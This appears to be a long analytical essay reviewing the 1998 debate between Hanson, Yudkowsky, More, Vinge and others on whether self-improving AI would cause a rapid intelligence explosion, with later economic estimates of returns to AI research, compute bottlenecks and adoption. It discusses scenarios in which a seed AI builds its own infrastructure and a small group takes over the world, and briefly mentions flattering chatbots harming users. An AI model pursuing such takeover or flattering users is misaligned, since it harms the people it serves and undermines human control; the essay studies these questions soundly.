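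Factory work is a better test. Hanson noted that workers' productivity improves more and more slowly, following a power law. Suppose the labour needed per unit falls by 20 per cent each time total output doubles. Faster workers gain experience faster, which creates feedback, but productivity still rises only as roughly the square root of time, and total time on the job must grow more than fourfold for each doubling of productivity. A runaway would require labour per unit to fall by more than half with each doubling of total output. However, factory workers repeat the same product and have less room for invention than a designer does.

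The third example was the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Hanson attributed it to better ways of thinking and teaching, and pointed out that scores had risen steadily without accelerating. This example is the weakest of the four because IQ has no natural unit. Testers build the scale from how people rank against one another, so a steady rise in points could reflect a steady, slowing or accelerating rise in ability.

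His last example was chip design. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up, because chips had become harder to design.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied that in these cases the improvements don't feed back into whatever produces them. The Flynn effect improves brains, but evolution designed them. Moore's law improves hardware and design tools, but the engineers' brains stay the same. He argued that an optimiser of constant ability will run out of good ideas, whereas one that becomes more intelligent can see improvements it couldn't see before.

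Hanson called Yudkowsky's view a theory of a "magic something else". IQ, knowledge, communication and design tools had all improved, but Yudkowsky counted none of them as intelligence. Hanson accepted that something else might exist but saw no reason to assume it was so powerful.

Yudkowsky was mostly right that rising IQ scores did not feed back into further gains, since few of the people whose scores rose were working on raising scores. He was wrong to find no feedback in chip design, where Sullivan had already described it. Yudkowsky thought the missing ingredient was a mind's freedom to edit its own design, but that freedom has no special power in itself. The question was how much it would help, and neither man had evidence on that.

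### Human-level minds and fast insects

More doubted that human-level AI would quickly make itself much smarter. Human-level minds already exist, and human cognitive scientists had not made themselves any smarter in the relevant sense, so he saw no reason why AIs of the same ability should do better. An AI might think faster than one person, but people can divide a problem among a whole research community. He thought that without better ideas about intelligence, speed would make little difference and large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

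Yudkowsky replied that people do not design their own brains, which weakens this comparison. People also cannot copy a brain, change the copy and go back to the original if the change fails, which they could do with a program. The history of AI research is better evidence for More's view. Thousands of human-level minds have worked on machine intelligence since 1998, with growing budgets, and progress took decades. More also granted that a superintelligence should find the next step easier than people find the first, so he accepted that the feedback existed but doubted its speed.

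Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, had a similar worry about hardware. If programmers could model the intelligence of a small insect, and forty years later had a million times the memory and speed, they would get "a lot of very fast insects". Going further would require better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or programs would have to evolve automatically. He expected this automatic evolution to be slow in many applications.

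Chislenko underestimated how much hardware could contribute. Much larger training runs have enabled neural networks, which are systems of simple adjustable units, to do a wider range of tasks. But developers also needed new network designs and enormous quantities of human writing, so he was right that computing power alone would not have been enough.

### A few big insights or many small ones

A machine might find the next big idea and leap ahead if a handful of ideas accounts for most of intelligence, but a sudden leap is harder to imagine if progress depends on thousands of small ideas. Hanson took the second view because he saw easy big wins as very rare in human history. He also saw growth as social, with the whole world economy improving together, and asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy big wins when nothing else had.

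Yudkowsky saw AI's history as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, argued that if half a dozen insights made up most of AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was far from true, he concluded that the many small insights that take years to learn must matter a great deal. He added that Lenat, whose EURISKO was on Yudkowsky's list of wins, had decided that researchers had already found most of the big ideas. Lenat had moved on to CYC, a project to enter huge numbers of everyday facts into a computer by hand.

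Yudkowsky promptly wrote a good part of the page. He gave one sentence each to five AI projects or methods, including neural networks, which he summed up as catching a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He also summed up general relativity, which takes two sentences to state and years to understand. On CYC, he wrote that "Lenat's wrong" and that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones.

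The relativity example supports Hanson at least as much as Yudkowsky. Someone who has read the two sentences still cannot do the physics, and Yudkowsky described the theory as one big insight into a structure made largely of small ones. In a message the next day, he accepted that a flaw such as "no big wins in intelligence" would probably count against any version of the Singularity.

John Clark thought the number of insights might not matter. Even if AI needed a billion small ones, he asked, what would happen if the rate of discovery rose astronomically? Progress could then be fast even if each insight was small. But this assumes the rise in the rate of discovery that the argument was supposed to establish, and Hanson said he would need to hear why anyone expected one.

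CYC did not lead to general AI, while the AI systems of the 2020s relied mainly on neural networks, so Yudkowsky had the better list of ideas. The evidence is more mixed on whether those ideas produced progress through a few big wins. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, suggests that a handful of algorithmic changes may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, and better data for much of the rest. But those algorithmic changes help more when a developer trains with more computing power, so their benefit arrived gradually as budgets grew, and a big insight of this kind would not make a machine with fixed hardware suddenly much smarter.

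### A new list at every level

In late September 1998 Hanson restated his argument in a form that Yudkowsky welcomed as "the kind of argument I wanted to hear". In it, an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10 per cent better. As the AI improves, it can test and implement ideas faster, but it has already used the most promising ones. So it has to test more ideas to find one that works, and each successful idea takes more work to implement.

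Yudkowsky accepted that each improvement makes the next one harder while an AI stays at a single level of intelligence, but he thought this missed the effect of moving between levels. He compared an AI to a climber whose arms grow longer on each rung. In his view, an AI that can reach the next rung will probably keep going, while one that can't will be stuck until a programmer helps. He argued that progress in human science looks smooth because many ordinary researchers work alongside an occasional genius. If all physicists were Newtons, and later all Einsteins, he thought progress would come in spurts with long gaps between them.

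Hanson answered that programmers also try their best ideas for new architectures first. Yudkowsky (1998), in *AI big wins*, explained that he meant the levels through which an AI pushes itself. In his view, the AI can write a new list of ideas after each real jump in intelligence, and if it cannot, the jump was too small and the AI has stalled. Hanson granted that lists get new items, but said this was equally true of many familiar kinds of growth in intelligence, which had rarely been faster than exponential.

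Yudkowsky also argued for a sharp jump by claiming that, for any reasonable function f, the equation y′ = f(y) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". This is false. If y′ is the square root of y, for example, y grows roughly as the square of time, which is neither flat nor sharp. The factory workers' learning curve is another feedback loop with intermediate growth. Yudkowsky's preferred model for technology improved by growing intelligence, t′ = eᵗ, reaches infinity in a finite time, but it has no term for rising difficulty.

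Brown's formula does contain one. He wrote that progress per unit of time is roughly

R × P × I / (T × C)

where R is the resources each researcher has, P the number of researchers, I their average intelligence, T the level of technology already reached, and C the time and effort that communication takes. T is in the denominator because advanced technology is harder to improve. But better technology also raises R and lowers C. If R rises in proportion to T and C falls in proportion, progress is proportional to T and growth is exponential. If intelligence rises in proportion to T as well, progress is proportional to T² and growth is hyperbolic. Brown did not claim these exact proportions. They show how intelligence enhancement could turn steady growth into a runaway even though every step is harder than the last, and also how much it would have to contribute.

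### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge offered a much more pessimistic rule about difficulty in his answer to More. He imagined someone in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had obviously never been possible. Vinge thought the most likely explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of a software system rises in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Attempts to build anything more complex would fail. He stressed that he was not claiming the rule was true, and called his wording a bungle because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

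If the rule holds, every doubling of hardware adds the same amount to software. Going from 1,000 units of hardware to 2,000 improves software only as much as going from 1 to 2. With hardware doubling every two years, software would improve by the same amount every two years, so its percentage growth would keep falling.

This would not necessarily prevent acceleration if the software also designed the hardware. Let h be the logarithm of hardware power. Software effectiveness is then proportional to h. If better software raises the percentage growth rate of hardware in proportion, then h′ is proportional to h, and both h and software effectiveness grow exponentially. Hardware power grows faster than exponentially, but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date. To stop this acceleration, hardware would also have to become harder to improve as it advanced.

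Current AI shows something like Vinge's logarithm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) fits a straight line between the logarithm of computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. The score rises by roughly 6.5 points per unit of the logarithm, so each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of points. But a point on the index has no fixed practical value, a problem Vinge admitted in his own rule. One more point could be worth far more to a research laboratory at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

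### Figures on research effort

Hanson asked for figures on hardware researchers in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), but no good answer appeared for about two decades. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and they saw the same pattern across other industries, products and firms. They concluded that exponential growth continued because large increases in research effort offset researchers' falling productivity.

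This strongly supports Hanson's claim that the tasks get harder, but it supports his conclusion less. An 18-fold rise over about twenty doublings means that each doubling took roughly 16 per cent more research than the one before, or d = 1.16. In the table's terms that is far below 2, and the series would still reach infinity in less than five years. If machine speed could fully replace additional researchers, the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured would only slightly delay a runaway.

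Their count leaves out improvements in the researchers' tools. Engineers in the 2010s had far better computers than engineers in the 1970s and still needed 18 times as many people, so the difficulty of each doubling rose more than 18-fold. For d to reach 2, the difficulty would have to rise about a millionfold over twenty doublings, and better tools would have to account for a factor of nearly 60,000. That seems high for tools that still depended on a human engineer, but nobody has measured the factor. It matters because the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario would be both tools and researchers.

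### Returns to AI research

Yudkowsky later made the size of these returns the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He called them "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down its return curves so that people could check them against history. His own evidence included human evolution, in which brains grew several times larger without any sign that each increase needed vastly more selection than the last. This is suggestive, but brains may have grown because language and culture made them more useful, not because they were easy to improve.

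Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the question in a single fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around human level, for instance if one missing insight had been holding back an otherwise capable system.

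"Equally hard" means different things in Bostrom's fraction and in Hanson's example. Bostrom counts units of intelligence, so constant recalcitrance means that each additional unit takes the same amount of work, and each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. If optimisation power comes from the system itself and grows in proportion to its intelligence, this is the case d = 2, and growth is exponential. In Hanson's engineer example, growth is explosive because each additional one percent gain takes the same amount of work, which requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises.

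Economists usually express the same threshold in terms of r, the number of times the output of research doubles when the total research ever done doubles. A runaway needs r above 1. Since d = 2^(1/r), r = 1 corresponds to d = 2. If tools are ignored, the chip figures give an r of nearly 5.

For AI software, r appears to be much closer to 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives estimates for several kinds of software, including computer chess, and notes that detailed records of software research over time are rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses that work and concludes, on inconclusive evidence, that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth. Forethought was somewhat more confident in 2025 that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

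A single r does not distinguish between having more machine researchers and having better ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that software that runs on less computing power lets a laboratory run more copies, while software that learns more from its training produces a more capable system. This distinction is close to Chislenko's point about insects. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) builds a model around the distinction. He objects to earlier models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace one outstanding AI researcher.

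In his model, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much research it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, progress eventually stalls because people still have to do the remaining tasks, while improving only capability spreads a fixed supply of computing power over more and more tasks. Runaway improvement therefore requires returns above 1 on both.

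Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of task that AI systems complete half the time, measured in the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled every four to seven months. He estimated returns to capability at 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and returns to efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values for the uncertain inputs at random, 49 per cent of draws led to a runaway.

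Tadepalli's 49 per cent covers any self-sustaining acceleration, however gentle, so it is not the chance of a hard takeoff. Efficiency returns of 1.07 correspond to d = 1.91, at which each doubling takes about 96 per cent as long as the one before. The ends of his interval correspond to d = 4.7 and d = 1.3. His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments. If AI labour cannot make up for a shortage of computing power, then according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion would require software to improve so easily that a constant number of human researchers could set one off by themselves. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that allowing for computing power cuts effective returns about threefold, to below 1.

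*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates that current systems fall below the threshold. It calculates that for progress to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch index would have to increase a laboratory's effective research effort by about 15 per cent. One point is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A rough look at the previous two years suggested that the real gain was smaller, though returns could rise as AI takes over more of the work.

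Even a loop with high returns will eventually run out of improvements. Nobody has come near that limit, but Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after AI takes over the research, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

The returns themselves should be easier to measure. In Tadepalli's model, the pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a runaway happens, and published estimates of that pace differ by a factor of about ten. A runaway occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. One proposal in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is to give research teams randomly assigned computing budgets and compare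 how much they improve their software.

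## Whether institutions, experiments and adoption would slow the effects

More doubted that AI would jump quickly beyond human level. He also doubted that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks of the first superintelligence, as he thought Vinge's scenario assumed. He argued that a superintelligence would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and work with people, companies and machines much slower than itself. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", with continuous effects on the world even if superintelligence appeared suddenly.

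He thought the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. A few superintelligences would join the existing economy and speed it up slightly, but would mostly work at the pace of the large organisations around them. If superintelligence came from closer links between people and machines, which he thought most likely, it could spread quickly and have more effect. He also allowed that physical change could be fast if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence, an exception that became important in the replies.

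### Waiting for the slowest step

Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to develop, with six years of thinking and four of trials and factory building. A mind a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about two days, but the trials and building would still take four years. Development would be two and a half times as fast, and an even faster mind would barely help. This limit holds only while nobody can shorten or avoid the slow steps. More's argument therefore assumes that the amount of testing stays roughly the same, but a better designer might choose a medicine that needs fewer trials.

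His main evidence was business computing. Companies had used computers for decades, but he saw productivity gains only from the mid-1990s, when they reorganised their work around the machines. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More drew on his work helping businesses adapt to change. He reported that projects to install customer-management software often failed, even though the software worked, because companies had planned badly and had not changed their procedures or their employees' incentives. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had also taken decades to have widespread effects.

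The computing example shows that organisations can take a long time to adapt to a useful technology. It probably overstates that delay, because early business computers were expensive and weak, so companies were partly waiting for better machines. Unlike those computers, a superintelligence could also plan a company's reorganisation, or run a new company that had no old procedures to replace.

More granted that the Web's quick spread suggested this lag was mostly shrinking, though he gave fuel cells as a counterexample. Kurzweil replied that adoption was speeding up along with everything else. He measured the time from a technology's invention until a quarter of Americans used it, and found that it was shrinking. But Kurzweil measured when people start using a technology, while More was talking about when organisations change enough to benefit from it, which can be much later.

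More and Kurzweil did not disagree by much. More guessed that the obstacles he described might delay the transition by a couple of years, or perhaps by 20. He even thought Kurzweil's formulas might understate the speed of the last stages, when practice caught up with technology.

### Resistance and shear

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar objection in terms of physics. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning that some kind of friction always keeps a quantity from becoming infinite. His examples of friction were glitches, failures of power and support, and attacks by outraged people the Singularity had left behind. He argued that a group that had advanced beyond everyone else's view would still need physical security, and would have to deal with the rest of humanity to get it.

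Friction does not always have this effect. In the hyperbolic equation X′ = gX², subtracting a drag of rX slows growth at first, but X still reaches infinity if it starts above r/g, because the growth term soon becomes much larger than the drag. A drag of rX³ prevents this, and X levels off at g/r. So Benford's argument works only if resistance strengthens faster than progress does. Power cuts probably would not intensify that way, but opposition from frightened people might. Even then, the level at which growth stops could be very high.

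Vinge was curious about what form the resistance would take, but he disagreed that the superhumans would depend on everyone else for physical power. He thought they would soon have their own infrastructure. However, they would first have to build it in a world that people still controlled.

Hal Finney expected resistance to appear as a split within society. Laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back, and others trying to hold everyone together. In the exchange between Finney and Hanson (1998), he called this "social shear" and said that such strain often ends catastrophically. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited growth.

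If Hanson was right, having many more new ideas would mostly mean that more of them sat waiting to be carried out. Society might still gain by having better ideas to choose from, but the pace of change would not rise in proportion to the number of ideas. The split Finney described, between people pushing ahead and everyone else, becomes dangerous if those pushing ahead can carry out their ideas without waiting for the rest.

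### Firms and markets as superhuman minds

In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan said he thought superhuman minds already existed. He observed that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, but firms combine many people's knowledge to make them, and markets let people form, break up and recombine firms as needed. A chief executive has an ordinary human consciousness but bases decisions on a superhuman amount of work by others. Sullivan credited language, money, writing and law with making this possible. He thought direct links between brains would change what it meant to be human, but he expected the process above the level of the individual to stay much the same, and an economist might see only "a modest increase in GNP".

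On this view, firms are superhuman minds that have existed for a long time and have often reorganised themselves without setting off runaway self-improvement. That is some evidence for More's position. However, firms consist of people, who think at human speed, take about twenty years to raise and cannot be copied. An AI would have none of these limits, so the history of firms is a poor guide to how fast an organisation of AIs could change.

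Sullivan's observation also makes it harder to treat institutions only as an obstacle. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that people who write about artificial general intelligence often imagine it as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. If society does much of its thinking through prices, contracts and firms, an AI would need another way to do that thinking before it could sweep them away.

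### Diffusion and the smallest group that could develop alone

Anders Sandberg asked whether one small group could get so far ahead that it dominated everyone else. Early users of a new technology gain an advantage, which makes them more likely to get the next technology early too. If this happens faster than technology spreads, the gap between groups widens.

He found several reasons to expect technology to spread. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow while only enthusiasts and the rich use the technology, then fast, then flat once most people have it. The technologies he looked at were also spreading faster than earlier ones had. In Sweden, the mobile phone was a luxury in the 1980s, and people still called it the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population owned one. An advanced group would gain by trading with a less advanced one, and scientists publish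 results that anyone can use.

The size of a lead depends on how fast the leader's capability grows and how fast others catch up. If the leader's capability doubles every 15 years and everyone else is a year behind, the leader is only about 5 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month, the same one-year lag makes the leader 4,096 times as capable as the others, but only twice as capable if they can copy each advance within a month. Sandberg recognised that amplifying intelligence could speed up both growth and the spread of advances, and he did not claim to know which effect would be larger.

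He also thought growing knowledge would make it harder for a small group to develop alone. As fields grow, people have to specialise, and a project needs specialists from more fields. A group can hire them, but then it is no longer small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) built a broader argument on the same division of labour. He thought futurists underestimated how much people depend on one another, perhaps because human minds evolved in small, largely self-sufficient tribes. What he called a "local singularity" would require a technology that a small group could keep advancing by itself, far enough to take over the world. He had seen no such technology. Chips, for example, kept getting harder to design, but a richer world could afford to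 spend more on designing them.

Yudkowsky conceded much of this in his reply to Hanson on the Extropians list. He thought a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a very large corporate laboratory, and more likely a large country. A small laboratory could manage it only if AI could already do much of the design work when nanotechnology arrived. The same condition would weaken Sandberg's estimate, because he counted human specialists. An AI that had learned every field could supply as many specialists as its computers could run, though it would still lack mines, factories and power stations.

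Sandberg defined a "dominant technology" as one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else, and he used nuclear weapons as a test case. The United States had the bomb first but could not enforce worldwide control over its development. He argued that to dominate, an owner would need a technology that nothing else could stop, including hiding and infiltration. The owner would also have to detect rival projects, be far enough ahead to prevent them, and be clearly willing to use the technology despite desperate counterattacks. He thought superintelligence was unlikely to meet these conditions because there would be earlier prototypes and competing groups.

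The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, so even a great military lead can be short. The case is less informative about AI because owning a bomb does not help anyone design the next one, whereas a self-improving technology might widen its owner's lead in four years.

### Nanotechnology as a fast way to build

Yudkowsky's main answer to the problem of slow factories was nanotechnology. In *Singularity Analysis*, he expected a seed AI's jump in intelligence to be large enough for it to create "rapid infrastructure", so it would not have to wait for human industry. He got this belief from Eric Drexler, the engineer who had proposed molecular machines, and admitted he had only an amateur's grasp of the subject.

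Bostrom thought superintelligence and nanotechnology would each lead to the other fairly soon. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and nanotechnology should make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain. He expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring fast progress but no Singularity, because people would still have to solve huge design problems and it would take several years before most things were made with nanotechnology. Superintelligence without nanotechnology might still count as a Singularity, especially for anyone who thinks minds and experiences are among the most important features of the world, but it would not turn the Earth into a computer within days.

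Yudkowsky preferred AI to come before nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he called AI the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. More's exception doesn't apply if AI comes first, because the superintelligence then has to develop nanotechnology using existing laboratories.

The reply therefore works only if molecular machines are possible, a superintelligence can design them with few experiments, and the first machines reproduce quickly. Hanson discussed the last condition in a 2003 message about local factories that could copy themselves within a year. In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, he wrote that the first country or company to build such factories could gain a large and sudden advantage, but that its size would depend on how cheap production already was, and its suddenness on how long a factory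 took to copy itself. If every factory keeps copying itself, one becomes about a thousand after ten rounds, which would take ten years at one round a year but ten weeks at one round a week.

Machines that can place atoms are also only part of a factory. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson put manufacturing at about 15 per cent of GDP and its physical capital at about 5 per cent. Nanotechnology was expected to directly reduce only the cost of that capital. A machine that could make anything from a design would also have to automate quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, which Hanson thought would need far better AI than existed. Yudkowsky's scenario includes far better AI, so this objection is much weaker against him than against people who expected nanotechnology to transform the economy by itself.

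Dan Clemmensen told the Extropians list in 1996 that with nanotechnology he would need only a design, matter and energy, and that anyone could then drop out of the global economy. Hanson replied that an economy also has to invent products, retool for them and market them. The next day, Clemmensen admitted that without a working example they both had only opinions. Hanson asked people who speculated about nanotechnology to acknowledge the uncertainties up front.

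*Singularity Analysis* listed solving the protein folding problem as one sign that an AI could advance technology. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, largely solved the prediction of protein structures. It replaced many slow laboratory measurements with computation, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and even with it, no one has built a working version of Drexler's general-purpose molecular factory.

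### Throw-away infrastructure

Vinge had a reply to Sandberg that did not depend on nanotechnology. Advanced regions had sometimes fallen behind because they were reluctant to scrap expensive old equipment. Vinge expected "throw-away" infrastructure to end this. New technologies would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, however much they had invested in the old ones. He added that the owners of the old infrastructure might see this as an enormous disaster.

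For this to happen, the new system must cost less to buy, install and run than the old one costs to keep running, because the owner has already paid for the old one. Switching to a better AI model can cost a company very little if it already uses a similar one, since it may only have to change a setting and run some checks. Upgrading a power grid, a hospital or a chip factory costs much more. Vinge's condition also leaves out laws, training and trust, which do not become easier to replace when equipment does.

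### Adoption in the 2020s

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor revived much of More's argument in their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*. The paper separates the invention of AI methods, their innovation into products, and the diffusion of those products. A large language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and goes further when people adapt their habits and institutions to what it can do. In a legal example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, building a better language model is invention, using it in a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

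Medicine offers some support for a slow third stage. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, a forecast he has since withdrawn. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55 per cent more radiologists since 2016. This shows that heavy use of AI need not quickly replace an occupation, but it isn't evidence of slow adoption, because the clinic adopted the technology aggressively.

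According to the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", so their account of how people and AI would divide up work does not cover it. More, by contrast, accepted the premise of superintelligence and argued that its effects would still be slow. Evidence that hospitals and law firms take years to absorb today's AI supports Narayanan and Kapoor directly, but supports More only if a much more capable system would face similar delays.

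Some effects of AI can appear before institutions change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes how AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users, surprised most observers, while widely predicted election manipulation had not happened. People could start using a chatbot as a companion before any firm reorganised its work, so the constraints More described had little effect there.

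### Computing power for experiments

AI research should be unusually well suited to fast change. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers do not have to wait for cells to grow or factories to open. But they have to share a limited supply of chips, and since 2025 researchers have disputed how much this would slow a laboratory with unlimited AI workers.

Economists describe the issue with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A fixed supply of computing power sets a ceiling on progress, however many workers there are, if the elasticity is below 1 but not if it is 1 or more. The table shows how much faster research would go in a standard model that gives labour and computing power equal weight and holds computing power fixed.

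| Elasticity | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 266 times | no limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity, or how easily labour can replace computing power, from the records of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In its basic model, labour could readily replace computing power, but in a second model, which allowed for the growing size of the most advanced systems, it could not. The same records therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on whether useful experiments have to be as large as the systems researchers want to improve.

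People who expect an explosion can argue that better researchers would learn more from each experiment, stop failing ones early and test ideas on small models. More efficient software would also let the same chips run more experiments. These replies hold if results from small models carry over to large ones. Such results often do, but not for improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If researchers have to test those improvements at full size, each generation of larger models uses up some of the computing power saved by better software.

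## What the history of economic growth was taken to show

In June 1998, three months before the discussion of Vinge's ideas, Hanson made two forecasts about the world economy that are hard to reconcile. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he told the Extropians list that the economy was doubling every 15 years and that, if history was a guide, it might switch within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. He was much more cautious in a journal paper of the same month, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), where he argued that no single technology was likely to bring such growth quickly, although all new technologies together might do so by about 2150.

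Both forecasts are about world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, and not directly about what machines can do. An AI could far surpass human level while world product kept growing at its usual rate, at least for a while.

### Supply and demand for capital

Hanson's paper starts from four growth rates. Over the previous few centuries, population had doubled roughly every 70 years, consumption per person every 35 and scientific progress every 15. Computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century. Many enthusiasts expected the whole economy to grow that fast, and Hanson asked what that would take.

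In Hanson's model, growth comes from capital, which means anything that helps to make products people want, including a musician's skill. Capital can also make more capital, and the rate at which it does so is the rate of return. If all possible investment projects are ranked from most to least profitable, investors work down the list and stop at the project that only just pays enough to tempt them. Technology determines which projects are on the list, but where investors stop depends on human nature, because impatient or cautious people want a higher return before they will save. Hanson thought evolution had largely fixed these preferences.

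An economy like this has two modes. In the slow mode, a slightly higher return leads people to save much more, so better technology mostly raises saving and barely changes returns. In the fast mode, saving is already near its limit, so better technology raises returns instead, and growth can become very fast.

Hanson thought that, even in the slow mode, competition would prevent a few spectacular inventions from speeding up growth. Because nobody owns the long-term right to develop a new kind of car or a popular series of films, rival investors start as soon as a project promises an ordinary return, even if waiting would be worth far more. By 1998 Microsoft's hold on operating systems gave it many attractive investments, but it had won that position in an open race, and its rivals had tried harder because they could see the later profits. Such races use up most of the extra return. To speed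 up growth, a technology has to improve the worst project that anyone in the world still funds.

This argument works only if investors expect the returns. They could not compete away the profits of a seed AI that surprised everyone, so the argument is weaker against Yudkowsky's scenario than against a technology that arrives gradually and in public.

### Investment bottlenecks

A technology that improves almost every project has to get past bottlenecks. Production needs land, energy, specialised workers, places to put waste, ways to reach customers, courts and official permission. If one of these inputs improves more slowly than the others, it eventually limits the whole process. Hanson gave the example of electricity. Even if generating it cost almost nothing, consumers would still pay for its transport, which made up most of the price. With computers, he thought the bottleneck was training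 people who understood both the machines and the work they were used for.

If an input accounts for 5 per cent of total costs and becomes free, those costs fall by 5 per cent. At its mid-1990s growth rate, the world economy gained that much in about eighteen months. Hanson added that bottlenecks apply to time as well as cost, which is close to More's reason for predicting a Surge.

### What the equations allow

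An appendix to the paper puts the argument into a small model with these quantities:

- *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *n* is the growth rate of population;
- *s* is the share of capital that people use to make more capital;
- *A* is the total return on that capital, and *r* is the market return that investors receive;
- *i*, the "internality", is the fraction of the total return that goes to the investor;
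- *p* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *a* measures their aversion to risk.

Three equations connect them:

r = p + a·g

r = i·A

g + n = s·A

Under the first, people who expect to be richer later need a higher return to give up spending now. Under the second, investors get only part of what their investments produce, for instance because others copy their inventions. Under the third, total consumption grows in line with how much people save and how productive their savings are.

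The first two equations give A = (p + a·g)/i. Putting this into the third gives g + n = s(p + a·g)/i, and solving for g gives

g = (s·p − i·n)/(i − a·s)

As s approaches i/a, the denominator approaches zero and growth rises without limit, even though human preferences do not change. The table uses Hanson's values of p = 3 per cent, n = 1.4 per cent, a = 1 and i = 0.5.

| Savings share, s | Total return, A | Market return, r | Growth per person, g |
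|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 0.49 | 160% | 80% | 77% |

The top row is Hanson's estimate for 1995. Most of the increase in growth comes from the last few points of saving.

Hanson printed a slightly different formula for g, with s(p − n) in the numerator. For 1995 it gives 3.4 per cent, which is g + n, the growth rate of total consumption. The error appears in both the web copy and the journal's PDF of his paper. It doesn't affect his conclusions, because both formulas go to infinity at the same value of s.

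For people with ordinary risk aversion (a = 1), he drew out three conditions for explosive growth:

- Investments must on balance benefit people other than the investor, so that i is below 1.
- Saving must come very close to i.
- The worst project that anyone funds must still have a very high return.

Hanson also needed population growth to stay below about twice its 1998 rate. The condition on i matters because people cannot save more than they have. If investments harmed outsiders and i were 1.2, growth per person would reach only 6.6 per cent a year even if people saved all their capital. Hanson had no measurement of i. He chose 50 per cent "somewhat arbitrarily" and called his ignorance of it a cause for concern.

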